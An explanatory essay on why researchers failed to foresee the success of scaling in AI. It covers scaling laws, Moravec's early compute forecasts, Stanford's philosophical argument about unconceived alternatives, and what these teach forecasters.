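# Why experts did not expect scaling to work, and what that teaches forecasters

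## What scaling is and what surprised people

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a model mainly by using more computing power, data and parameters, with little change to its design. Between about 2012 and 2022, scaling moved neural networks from the margins of the field to its centre, which most researchers had not expected. Perhaps nobody had thought of this approach, perhaps experts had considered and rejected it, or perhaps they had accepted it but underestimated how far it would go. To avoid a similar mistake, forecasters need to know which of these happened, and that requires some knowledge of the technology.

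A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, called parameters, adds up the products and passes on a result. Training starts with random parameters. The network processes an example, and a procedure measures how wrong the output is and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After millions of repetitions, the network can label a photograph or continue a sentence by rules that no programmer wrote.

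A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next word of a text (strictly the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). Wei points out in *Intuitions on language models* that this seemingly trivial task contains millions of others, because a model that predicts well over a large part of the internet has to complete the answer keys of arithmetic exams, the last lines of film reviews and the entries in Spanish phrasebooks. Most recent language models are transformers, in which each position in a text draws directly on other positions through a mechanism called attention. Unlike older recurrent networks, which worked through a text in order, a transformer processes all the positions of a training text at once. This suits parallel chips and makes large models practical.

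### The scaling law

Loss measures how badly a model predicts its data. For a language model, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For a single token, a p of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a p of 0.1 gives 2.3, and a p of 1 gives 0.

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They plotted loss against parameters, data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). On logarithmic axes the points fell close to straight lines, some spanning more than six orders of magnitude. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to these three quantities. Within reasonable limits, the network's design hardly mattered. The ratio of its width to its depth could vary fortyfold with only a slight effect on loss.

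This looks like a weak reason to buy computers. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute, used as well as possible, multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Doubling the parameters multiplies it by 0.95. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

The form in most common use now comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

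L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the added loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers estimate E and the positive constants A, B, a and b from their measurements. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Compute is C ≈ 6ND, so on a fixed compute budget, a bigger model has to train on less data.

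Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had advised using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to the 2020 study's small models and to its parameter counts, which left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Shortly before, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, had shown that the constants published in 2022 fitted that study's data poorly, because the fitting program had stopped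 too early and the paper had rounded its figures too coarsely. Their replacement constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37.

With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, divided equally between parameters and data, would lower the loss to 1.92. The part above the floor would shrink by a third, but the total would fall by less than 3%, so the predicted gain still looks small after the correction.

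The formula also predicts large runs poorly from small ones, and does worse as the gap in compute widens, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When these fits were projected to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, although some of that spread reflects imperfect fitting. The practical advice is more reliable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that because the fitted values of a and b are nearly equal, the best ratio of data to parameters hardly changes with the compute budget. Loss is therefore predictable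 in the sense that it keeps falling along a curve of roughly known shape, but the curve can't reliably predict the loss of a model hundreds of times larger.

### From image recognition to reasoning models

The first big surprise came in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs had to assign photographs to 1,000 categories. An error meant that the right label was missing from a program's top five guesses. A neural network with 60 million parameters, trained on 1.2 million images, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trace the design to the multilayer networks of the 1980s, which they believe lacked labelled data and computation. The winners also added newer techniques to speed up training and to stop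 the network from memorising its examples, so the result was not due to scaling alone. Training took less than a week on two consumer graphics cards.

In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, mainly as a better and faster way to do machine translation. Many specialists were unimpressed. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers about those years. One of them, the linguist Tom McCoy, recalled that a research team discussed that summer whether to look into transformers and decided they were "a flash in the pan".

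In 2020 OpenAI built GPT-3, which had nearly the same design as its predecessor GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. That was ten times more than any earlier non-sparse language model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 could take on a new task from a written instruction or a few examples in its input, with no further training. Christopher Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Quanta Magazine that he had tried GPT-3 on recent students' dissertation topics and concluded that five years' work could now be reproduced in a month. The wider public met the technology when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

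From 2024 onward, developers also built reasoning models. These receive extra training by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. They write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so using more compute to run a model also improves its results.

In late 2026 the strongest models work as agents, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and solve research problems that specialists had not solved. Their abilities still surprise even insiders. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported that the physicist Andrew Strominger chose a problem that a concerted joint effort had failed to solve and gave it to OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal model eventually solved the whole problem. Neither Strominger nor Alex Lupsasca, a physicist who works at OpenAI, had expected a breakthrough, and Lupsasca thought the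 model would probably fail on the problem.

### What there was to foresee

"Scaling works" bundles together at least three claims, and a person could have been right about one and wrong about the next.

One claim is that loss falls predictably with scale. The evidence for this was good by 2020, and GPT-3 strengthened it. Brown and colleagues extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude and saw only a slight departure from it. But someone could accept this and still be unimpressed, because the formula for loss doesn't predict what a model can do.

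The core of the scaling hypothesis is a separate and much bolder claim, that scaling up simple, general networks produces broadly intelligent behaviour as well as lower loss. The evidence for this is uneven. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. Any one task is a tiny part of all text, so performance on it can jump even when the average over all text improves slowly. Wei sorted 202 test tasks by how they responded to scale: 29% improved smoothly, 33% jumped, 22% stayed flat, and most of the rest showed no clear relation to scale. Models with similar losses can also differ noticeably in ability. The formula puts the losses of Gopher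 and Chinchilla about 0.03 apart, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad exam-style benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models), while Gopher scored about 60%.

No one could have predicted those numbers from the loss curve. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers from several disciplines who discussed GPT-3 at a workshop found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

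The remaining claim is that somebody will pay for the compute. This is a forecast about companies and investors, so technical insight alone does not settle it. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued for scale more forcefully than almost anything else of its time. It put the cost of training GPT-3 at about five million dollars, called that cheap by the standards of governments and industry, and predicted that models would grow much further. Branwen also thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, let alone start an "arms race", but many did. According to Ganguli and colleagues, one reason is that a scaling law lets a developer estimate what a given improvement will cost before spending anything, which lowers the risk of the investment. The predictability of loss therefore helped to attract the money for compute.

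Reasonable doubts about each claim compound quickly. A hypothetical expert in 2018 might have given an 80% chance to loss continuing to fall, a 40% chance to general abilities if it did, and a 40% chance to sufficient funding if both of those held. None of these estimates looks foolish, but together they give about a 13% chance that all three would hold, so the expert would have concluded that scaling would probably not get far.

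There are three ways experts can fail to foresee how well a route will work. The route may be an unconceived alternative, which nobody has thought of even though the evidence available at the time would support it. It may be a rejected alternative, which somebody has proposed but most experts dismiss or ignore. Or experts may accept the route but underestimate it because they expect its gains to run out too soon.

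Examples of researchers rejecting scaling are easy to find. Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that most computer vision researchers before 2012 assumed a network would never learn to classify natural images from labelled examples alone. But they were on the winning side and had some reason to exaggerate the contrast. Statements made before the results were known are better evidence. Early in 2020, researchers who had seen a doubling of model size add only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, wrote that ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". Within months, GPT-3 beat the previous best score on that test by 18 percentage points.

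Many people underestimated how well scaling would work, including some who favored the approach. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that he remembered a background assumption that transformers would not get much better than BERT, Google's 2018 model, without new breakthroughs. He was speaking years later, so hindsight may have shaped his memory. *The Scaling Hypothesis* acknowledges a similar error, having expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters.

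The best candidate for something unconceived is the ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the input, which is narrower than scaling itself. The same essay calls this ability unpredicted, though GPT-2 had already shown traces of it. Each kind of failure needs a different correction. To allow for routes nobody has conceived of, forecasters have to reserve some probability for "none of the above". To avoid wrongly rejecting a route, they need to put more weight on options already on the list. To avoid underestimating a known route, they need a higher or wider estimate of how far it will go.

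Whether a forecaster needs to change their approach depends on their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of twenty milestones, such as a model passing a particular exam within a year. If they are well calibrated, about two of the milestones will happen. If eight happen, or 40%, the forecaster was too sceptical. A single event can't show this. Someone who in 2012 gave scaling a 10% chance of working may have been well calibrated, since one in ten such events should happen. Even twenty AI milestones provide less information than twenty unrelated events, because a single cause, such as a much larger model, can make eight of them happen together.

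## The philosophical argument that scientists miss serious alternatives

Of the three ways to misjudge a research route, philosophers of science have most closely studied the failure to think of it at all. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, argued that scientists regularly fail in this way, first in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) and then in the book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives and used it to argue against scientific realism, the view that the central claims of our best theories are at least probably or approximately true.

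Scientists often choose a theory by elimination. They list the possible explanations, rule out all but one and accept the survivor. A doctor who rules out flu and pneumonia and therefore diagnoses bronchitis reasons in the same way, and will be wrong if the patient has a disease that never crossed the doctor's mind. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Scientists often accept a fundamental theory because they have eliminated every rival on their list.
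2. Elimination is reliable only if the list contains the true theory.
3. In nearly every field, past scientists repeatedly left off later theories that their own evidence supported about as well as the theory they accepted.
4. Today's scientists are probably no better at thinking of such theories.
5. So today's lists are probably incomplete too, and scientists should not believe a fundamental theory merely because it survived elimination.

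Stanford infers that scientists today probably miss serious alternatives because past scientists did, and he calls this inference the new induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives his example from mechanics, in which the followers of Aristotle, Descartes and Newton each had evidence that also supported later theories nobody had thought of yet.

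An older argument, the pessimistic induction, is that today's theories may be false because many successful past theories turned out to be false. The usual reply is that today's theories are far more precise and successful. That reply doesn't address Stanford's version, which, as Muntean (2025) stresses, is about scientists, not theories. Modern physics may be much better than Newton's, but it is harder to believe that modern physicists are more imaginative than Newton.

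Stanford considers only serious alternatives, which excludes stock philosophical doubts such as an evil demon who fakes all our experience. His evidence that the alternatives were serious is that later scientists accepted them. He concedes that a historical pattern gives only fallible evidence about the present.

### Darwin, Galton and Weismann on heredity

Stanford's main evidence is the nineteenth-century search for the mechanism of heredity, which takes up about ninety pages of the book. *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006) also discusses it. Darwin's theory of evolution required offspring to inherit variations, but when he wrote *On the Origin of Species* he could not explain how they did. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, he published his answer in 1868 as the "provisional hypothesis of Pangenesis".

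In his theory of pangenesis, as Novick and Scholl describe it in *Presume It Not*, Darwin proposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules. These circulate, multiply by dividing and gather in the reproductive cells, and they direct growth in the offspring. Since gemmules come from the parent's own tissues, a change that the parent acquired during life could reach the child. Darwin could also explain why ancestral traits reappear, by gemmules that had lain dormant for generations, and why some animals regrow a limb, by gemmules drawn to the site of the amputation.

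Darwin assumed that the parent's body produces the features of the child's body through gemmules. He did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same hereditary material, as modern genetics holds. Similarly, two pictures can match because one is a photograph of the other or because both were printed from the same negative. Darwin could not have determined from the resemblance alone which account was right.

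Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, proposed a theory of shared hereditary material. But Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, recounts two possibilities that Galton overlooked. The effect of one hereditary unit might depend on its relations to other units, and the material might encode organs without turning into them. August Weismann, a German biologist, did not conceive of a process that would leave a complete copy of the hereditary information in every specialised cell, such as a skin or liver cell.

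Darwin is an imperfect example of a scientist missing an alternative. Once Galton had presented the common-cause theory to him, he no longer lacked the idea, but he still did not grasp its strength. Privately, he was sure of his own theory, pangenesis. He wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker that if it was stillborn, it would reappear one day, "begotten by some other father, and christened by some other name".

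Other biologists were much less sure. Darwin had first worked out the hypothesis in the 1840s, and according to *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010) it did not fit the newer cell biology of the 1860s. Novick and Scholl show that the critic George Henry Lewes thought it grouped the facts better than any earlier attempt, but objected that Darwin had inferred all its elements and proved none. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns in it, beginning with the existence of gemmules. Novick and Scholl conclude that biologists have long held to a stricter standard than elimination. Before they accept a cause, they want evidence that it exists and can produce such effects, and they don't count how much it would explain as that evidence.

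That is a good defence against the charge that biologists believed too much, but it does not show that they had thought of the right theory. Lewes and Delpino could tell that pangenesis was poorly supported without knowing what would replace it. A forecaster can likewise tell that a list of research routes is poorly supported without knowing what would replace it.

### Whether science now searches better

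Darwin, Galton and Weismann were three people working within about 25 years of each other in a small scientific community. Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith, two other philosophers, objected that the failures of individuals don't show that science as a whole fails. As Ruhmkorff points out, other scientists supplied each of the missing ideas fairly soon by historical standards. Today's scientific communities are far larger and share information faster, so together they may think of the serious alternatives even if each member misses as many as Darwin did.

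Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, argues that science has become worse at exploring alternatives even as it has grown. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most researchers were amateurs with private means or patrons, and could pursue ideas their colleagues thought foolish. Professional scientists need their colleagues' good opinion to make a living. After the Second World War, governments began to fund academic research through competitive proposals, so a scientist now has to persuade a panel of peers before starting the work. In large laboratories, junior researchers work on their seniors' programmes.

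Stanford supports this with figures from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The median age at which researchers with PhDs first led a project on one of the agency's grants rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Investigators under 40 won more than half of the agency's competitive awards in 1980 and less than 17% in 2003. Stanford also cites an experiment in which reviewers rated fictitious medical studies more highly when they supported conventional treatments than when they supported unorthodox ones with equally strong evidence. Faster communication among scientists may not help, because in Kevin Zollman's mathematical models of scientific communities it brings agreement sooner but also makes the group more likely to settle on a mistaken view.

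This is decent evidence that academic science has become more cautious, but weaker evidence that scientists think of fewer alternatives, because Stanford has no count of missing theories for either period. A panel can turn down an unorthodox proposal only if somebody has written one, so much of his evidence concerns ideas that scientists had but could not pursue. Some ideas probably never reach a proposal. In one survey, two-thirds of applicants to the National Science Foundation agreed that it was unlikely to fund high-risk exploratory research, and people who expect a refusal may stop looking for such ideas. The argument also applies only to academic science, since a company or a rich backer can pay for work that no panel would approve.

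### A sample made up of failures

Ruhmkorff raises a different difficulty, about how Stanford picked his cases. Suppose only four serious theories are possible in a field, and scientists think of them one at a time, each replacing the one before. A historian who studies the first three will find an unconceived alternative every time. But anyone who expects the same of the fourth will be wrong, because there are no alternatives left to find. If forty theories were possible, the first three episodes would look the same. So we can't tell from a history of replaced theories whether a field has nearly run out of alternatives or has hardly begun to find them.

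Stanford also can't correct the sample by adding theories that scientists still accept, because he can't name the missing rivals to those theories and his opponents can't prove that there are none. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are without ever being able to record that a place has no tigers.

The objection shows that Stanford's evidence does not establish his conclusion, but it does not show that present lists of alternatives are complete. Ruhmkorff says that realists have no evidence of completeness either. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) suggests that such evidence may emerge in the long run. Collections of famous technological surprises have the same defect as Stanford's sample. They can show how a surprise came about, but estimating how often surprises happen also requires counting the occasions when the experts' list was good enough.

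### When an unsuccessful search is evidence

Even Stanford limits the argument to theories about parts of nature remote from human perception. He accepts that microscopic organisms exist, because the evidence for them does not rest on eliminating alternatives. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends a more modest use of the new induction, as a way to understand science's mixed record rather than as a reason to doubt science in general. If the risk of missing serious alternatives varies between fields, there should be some way to tell where it is high.

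Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, offers one. Let a be the probability, before anyone searches, that a theory has no serious rival. Let s be the probability that the search would have found a rival if one existed. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that there is no rival becomes

a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − s))

If a is 20%, a failed search that had a 90% chance of finding an existing rival raises it to 71%, but one that had a 30% chance raises it only to 26%. Dellsén argues that these chances depend on the scientific community and on how long it has accepted the theory. A theory that thousands of people have tried to replace for a century is safer than one that a few people adopted last year. This version of the objection about modern science is easier to defend. A larger community and more time help where people look for rivals, and Stanford's complaint about cautious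 funding is in effect a claim that s has fallen.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, turned the same idea into a theorem. They wanted to know whether a failure to find rivals can support a theory that nobody can yet test, such as string theory in physics. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the failure raises the probability that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. The theorem assumes that the failure is evidence about adequacy only through the number of rivals that exist, and that this number is independent of the problem's difficulty. More rivals must never make a failed search or an adequate theory more likely, and greater difficulty must never make a failed search less likely. Finally, for at least two possible numbers of rivals, the smaller number must make both a failed search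 and an adequate theory strictly more likely.

The proof compares possible numbers of rivals two at a time. Let y_i be the probability that there are exactly i rivals. Let t_i be the probability of T in that case, and f_i the probability of F, averaged over levels of difficulty. Then

P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ y_i y_k (t_i − t_k)(f_i − f_k)

where the sum runs over all pairs i and k. If i is the smaller number, neither bracket can be negative. If i is the larger, neither can be positive. Each product is therefore zero or more, at least one is more than zero, and the total is positive. The result still holds if there might be infinitely many rivals, provided one isn't certain of it.

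The theorem guarantees some support, but perhaps very little. The main reason, as Dawid and colleagues note, is that scientists may have found no rival because the problem is too hard for them. Suppose a physicist starts with even odds on whether any rival exists, and even odds on whether the problem is easy or hard. If rivals exist, the search misses them 10% of the time on an easy problem and 90% of the time on a hard one. A fruitless search then raises the chance that no rival exists from 50% to 67%, but it raises the chance that the problem is hard by almost as much, from 50% to 63%.

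Tushar Menon objected that the no alternatives argument has real force only if one begins with contrived probabilities for the number of rivals. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that such probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument* objects that the proof can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that evidence from outside a theory's own observations can support it. Dawid and colleagues suggest checking how often similar theories in the same research programme have predicted new results correctly. If they often have, serious rivals are probably scarce there.

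They also give an example where physicists trusted the lack of alternatives at the right level of detail. From the 1980s, particle physicists believed that only the Higgs mechanism could account for their data, and expected a particle collider to confirm it. They were not that confident in any one version of the mechanism. An expert can know every general approach and still be unaware of most of the particular designs.

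### From theories to methods and futures

The argument so far is about theories, but a research route is a method. In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom starts from the familiar worry about the catch-all, the possibility that every listed theory is false, and extends it to observations, models, predictions, explanations, methods, instruments, experiments and values. Researchers who have never thought of an instrument can't plan the observations it would make possible, so they may never meet the evidence for a theory they also haven't thought of.

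Rowbottom's discussion of models comes closest to the question of scaling. A theory usually predicts little until somebody builds a workable model from it. For at least a hundred years after Newton, nobody could tell how much classical mechanics could predict, because physicists had not yet invented the necessary models and mathematical reformulations. Rowbottom gives the example of Laplace's equations for the tides. Mathematicians struggled with them for well over a century until modern computers arrived, and it took some decades more before computers were large enough to represent the world's oceans in sufficient detail. Scientists had the theory but couldn't see how much it would predict. This is underestimation in the sense used earlier, although the cause was a shortage of models and computing power.

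Virmajoki (2022), in *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future*, applies the argument to scenario writing. People who write scenarios tend to assume that anyone can imagine a wide range of futures with enough effort and the right exercises. Virmajoki doubts this, partly because limits on what people can imagine in one area affect what they can imagine in others. A forecast about one technology, for example, depends on what the forecaster can imagine about materials, prices and institutions. He also rejects a rule, used by some historians, that a past scenario was plausible only if people at the time considered it. Some physicists in the late nineteenth century thought that fundamental change in physics was impossible, but it still happened. Waiting until somebody produces the alternative does not work either, because for the future this would mean bringing an outcome about before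 anyone could call it possible.

Virmajoki also notes a limit to the parallel with science. If physicists have missed a rival theory, they have a reason to doubt the theory they hold. But musicians could have performed the Beatles' "Yesterday" in ways that nobody has thought of, and that is no reason to think something is wrong with the song.

Two incompatible theories can't both be true, so every serious rival that scientists overlooked makes the theory they chose less probable. The same isn't true of methods, because more than one can work. Hand-written rules, neural networks and something nobody has tried may all be good enough for the same task. An overlooked method gives people another way to reach the goal without making the known ones any worse. It weakens only the claim that a particular method is the best or the only one.

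Methods also succeed to different degrees, at different prices and at different times. Cheaper computers don't make a theory truer, but a method that was useless on one generation of machines may be the best available two generations later. An expert who dismissed it could have been right about the machines of the day and wrong only to assume that the method would stay useless. An engineer can also often find out whether a method works by building it, without first ruling out the alternatives. This removes much of the danger that Stanford describes, as long as somebody tries the method. Experts' opinions therefore matter most for the methods that nobody will pay to test.

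### A test for technological surprises

Some of the best-known upheavals in science don't fit Stanford's account, because scientists knew of the winning idea long before they accepted it. Frost-Arnold collects examples in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* Ptolemy considered whether the Earth might rotate, move or lie away from the centre of the universe, and argued against all three. Eighteenth-century chemists and physicists knew the view that heat is the motion of a body's parts, but most of the leading ones preferred to think of heat as a substance. Alfred Wegener's theory of drifting continents is another case. More imagination would not have helped these scientists, because they already knew the right idea and either judged it badly or judged it well on evidence that later proved misleading.

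The first thing to find out about any technological surprise is whether somebody had described the route to it beforehand, specifically enough for others to act on it. Deciding what counts as specific enough is hard. A defender of Stanford could say that Ptolemy never conceived of the real alternative, since he knew nothing of Newton's physics. Frost-Arnold answers that "the Earth rotates" is true even without the details, and that reasoning by elimination requires only that a true theory be on the list. He adds that some early statements were detailed anyway. Daniel Bernoulli published a theory of gases very like the modern one in 1738, about a century before scientists widely accepted it. Ruhmkorff is stricter and counts only fully developed theories, which excludes the atomism of the ancient Greek philosopher Democritus.

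To count as proposing a method, a statement has to be specific enough to act on. "Machines will one day think" may be true, but it gives an engineer nothing to do. "Train this kind of network on a hundred times as many examples, and it will recognise speech better than our rules do" specifies a system, a change to make and a result to expect. A laboratory could act on it even if the author had guessed the wrong factor. If somebody wrote something of this kind, the experts who were later surprised had rejected or underestimated the route. If nobody did, the route was an unconceived alternative, unless no evidence of the time supported it, since experts can't be faulted for failing to make a lucky guess.

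The test can go wrong in two ways. A reader who knows what happened later can easily read a precise prediction into a vague old sentence. And a historian who finds no early statement has done the kind of search Dellsén describes, so the result means little unless the search would probably have found one if it existed. For scaling, the test also has to be applied separately to each of the three claims, about loss, general abilities and funding.

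## What researchers wrote about scale before it worked

The idea that artificial intelligence lacked computing power more than clever programs is at least fifty years old. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Hans Moravec (1976), who was working on computer vision at Stanford, used human vision to estimate the shortage. He reckoned that the human visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, such as detecting edges, each on an image of a million points. The laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe needed 160 seconds for one of these operations, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He put the general gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at about a factor of a million, and thought that electronics could close it within ten years.

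Moravec compared AI research to early aviation. An engineer with a weak engine has to get the wing almost exactly right, but "with enough power anything will fly". Researchers with slow machines were looking for shortcuts that needed little computation and might not exist. With faster machines, they could try many crude schemes and improve the ones that worked.

A file dated seventeen days later contains a reply under the initials of John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) expresses doubt that the ideas of the day would be enough even with a billion times the computing power, and argues that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. It allows that the shortest path might still include Moravec's millionfold increase. Its strongest objection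 uses Moravec's own figures, by which a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force solution to vision existed, he could have demonstrated it slowly on a single picture.

This was a good objection, because Moravec had no vision program that only needed a faster computer to work. He suggested that more computing power would help people find one, and that is roughly what happened. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest needs little computing to label one picture, but finding its parameters took several days of training on more than a million labelled pictures.

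### Moravec's later forecasts

Moravec kept the argument and revised the figures. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how the estimates changed:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | What would supply them | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | a supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
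| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | a $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

The first two dates depended on funding that nobody offered. The computers that AI researchers used stayed at about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) until about 1990.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec came much closer to the modern idea of scaling, because by then he had brought in learning. He observed that carefully hand-written programs did best at 1 MIPS, but that at 100 MIPS a program had more parameters than its programmers could adjust, and learning worked better. Programs that read printed letters had moved from hand-built detectors to learning typefaces from examples, and a speech recogniser called Sphinx II had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. Moravec expected manufacturers to train programs on machines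 perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, then copy the results into robots with modest processors. The chatbot industry now works in much the same way.

The economist Robin Hanson was interested but not persuaded. In *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that chess, vision, speech and handwriting had improved with faster machines, but that many AI researchers had avoided these areas because they seemed limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen areas that seemed limited by knowledge, where the work was to write down what people know, and Hanson doubted that faster computers would help there. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge,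 Moravec put his hope in a commercial robot industry, which would have to collect it by trial and error.

In the same exchange Moravec wrote that learning methods more specialised than neural networks seemed "much superior for robots". He foresaw large-scale training but rejected neural networks, which would later benefit most from it.

Others drew the opposite lesson from the same growth in hardware. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the computer scientist Jim Gray, who said in June 1999 that by such estimates supercomputers should be nearing human intelligence. Since they were not, Gray concluded that "we are missing something very fundamental". Branwen answers that nobody had been allowed to tie up a supercomputer for years to find out.

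### Measurements of what more data does

The knowledge that Hanson asked about eventually came from text that people had put online for other purposes. Banko and Brill (2001) noted in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* that hundreds of billions of words were already available online, about as many as Gopher trained on two decades later. Researchers at the time were still comparing their methods on a million words or fewer.

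Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft trained several simple learning methods to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "principle" and "principal". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label it by hand. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, the most they used. They suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between new algorithms and more data. They also regarded the free labels as a lucky feature of that one task. Language models get free labels from any text, because they learn to predict each word from the words before it.

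*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), by Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google, reported that translations kept improving as the team counted short word sequences in more text, up to two trillion words. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, also at Google, argued more generally that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. An expert could accept both claims and still expect progress to stall, because a table of phrase counts helps little with a sentence unlike those it was built from, and more data makes such sentences rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

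The decisive measurements for neural networks came in 2017, when Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on growing amounts of data. In each case error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between about −0.07 and −0.35, so doubling the data cut the error by between 5% and 22%. A better network design lowered the whole error curve without making it noticeably steeper. These results contained most of the claim about loss that Kaplan and colleagues made famous about two years later. A laboratory could use them to estimate how much data a given improvement would require.

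### Prediction as a test of intelligence

The bolder claim, that a machine that predicts well enough will be generally capable, has roots in an experiment by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1951 Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Programs using the statistics of short letter sequences later reached 1.46 bits per character.

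People did better because they used what they knew about language and the world. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes a 2011 paper in which Ronan Collobert and colleagues therefore asked whether a program could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" by closing the remaining gap of 0.2 bits between people and programs.

Matt Mahoney, another computer scientist, had argued in 1999 that text compression was a good test of artificial intelligence. A compressor gives shorter codes to letters it predicts are likely, so better prediction allows better compression. From 2006 the Hutter Prize, funded by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, paid anyone who could compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia further than the previous winner. But the rules limited running time and memory, and they added the size of the decompression program to the size of the compressed file. An entry using GPT-3 would have had to count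 the model itself, which takes hundreds of gigabytes to store. Large models therefore could not win a contest set up by some of the people most convinced that prediction amounted to intelligence.

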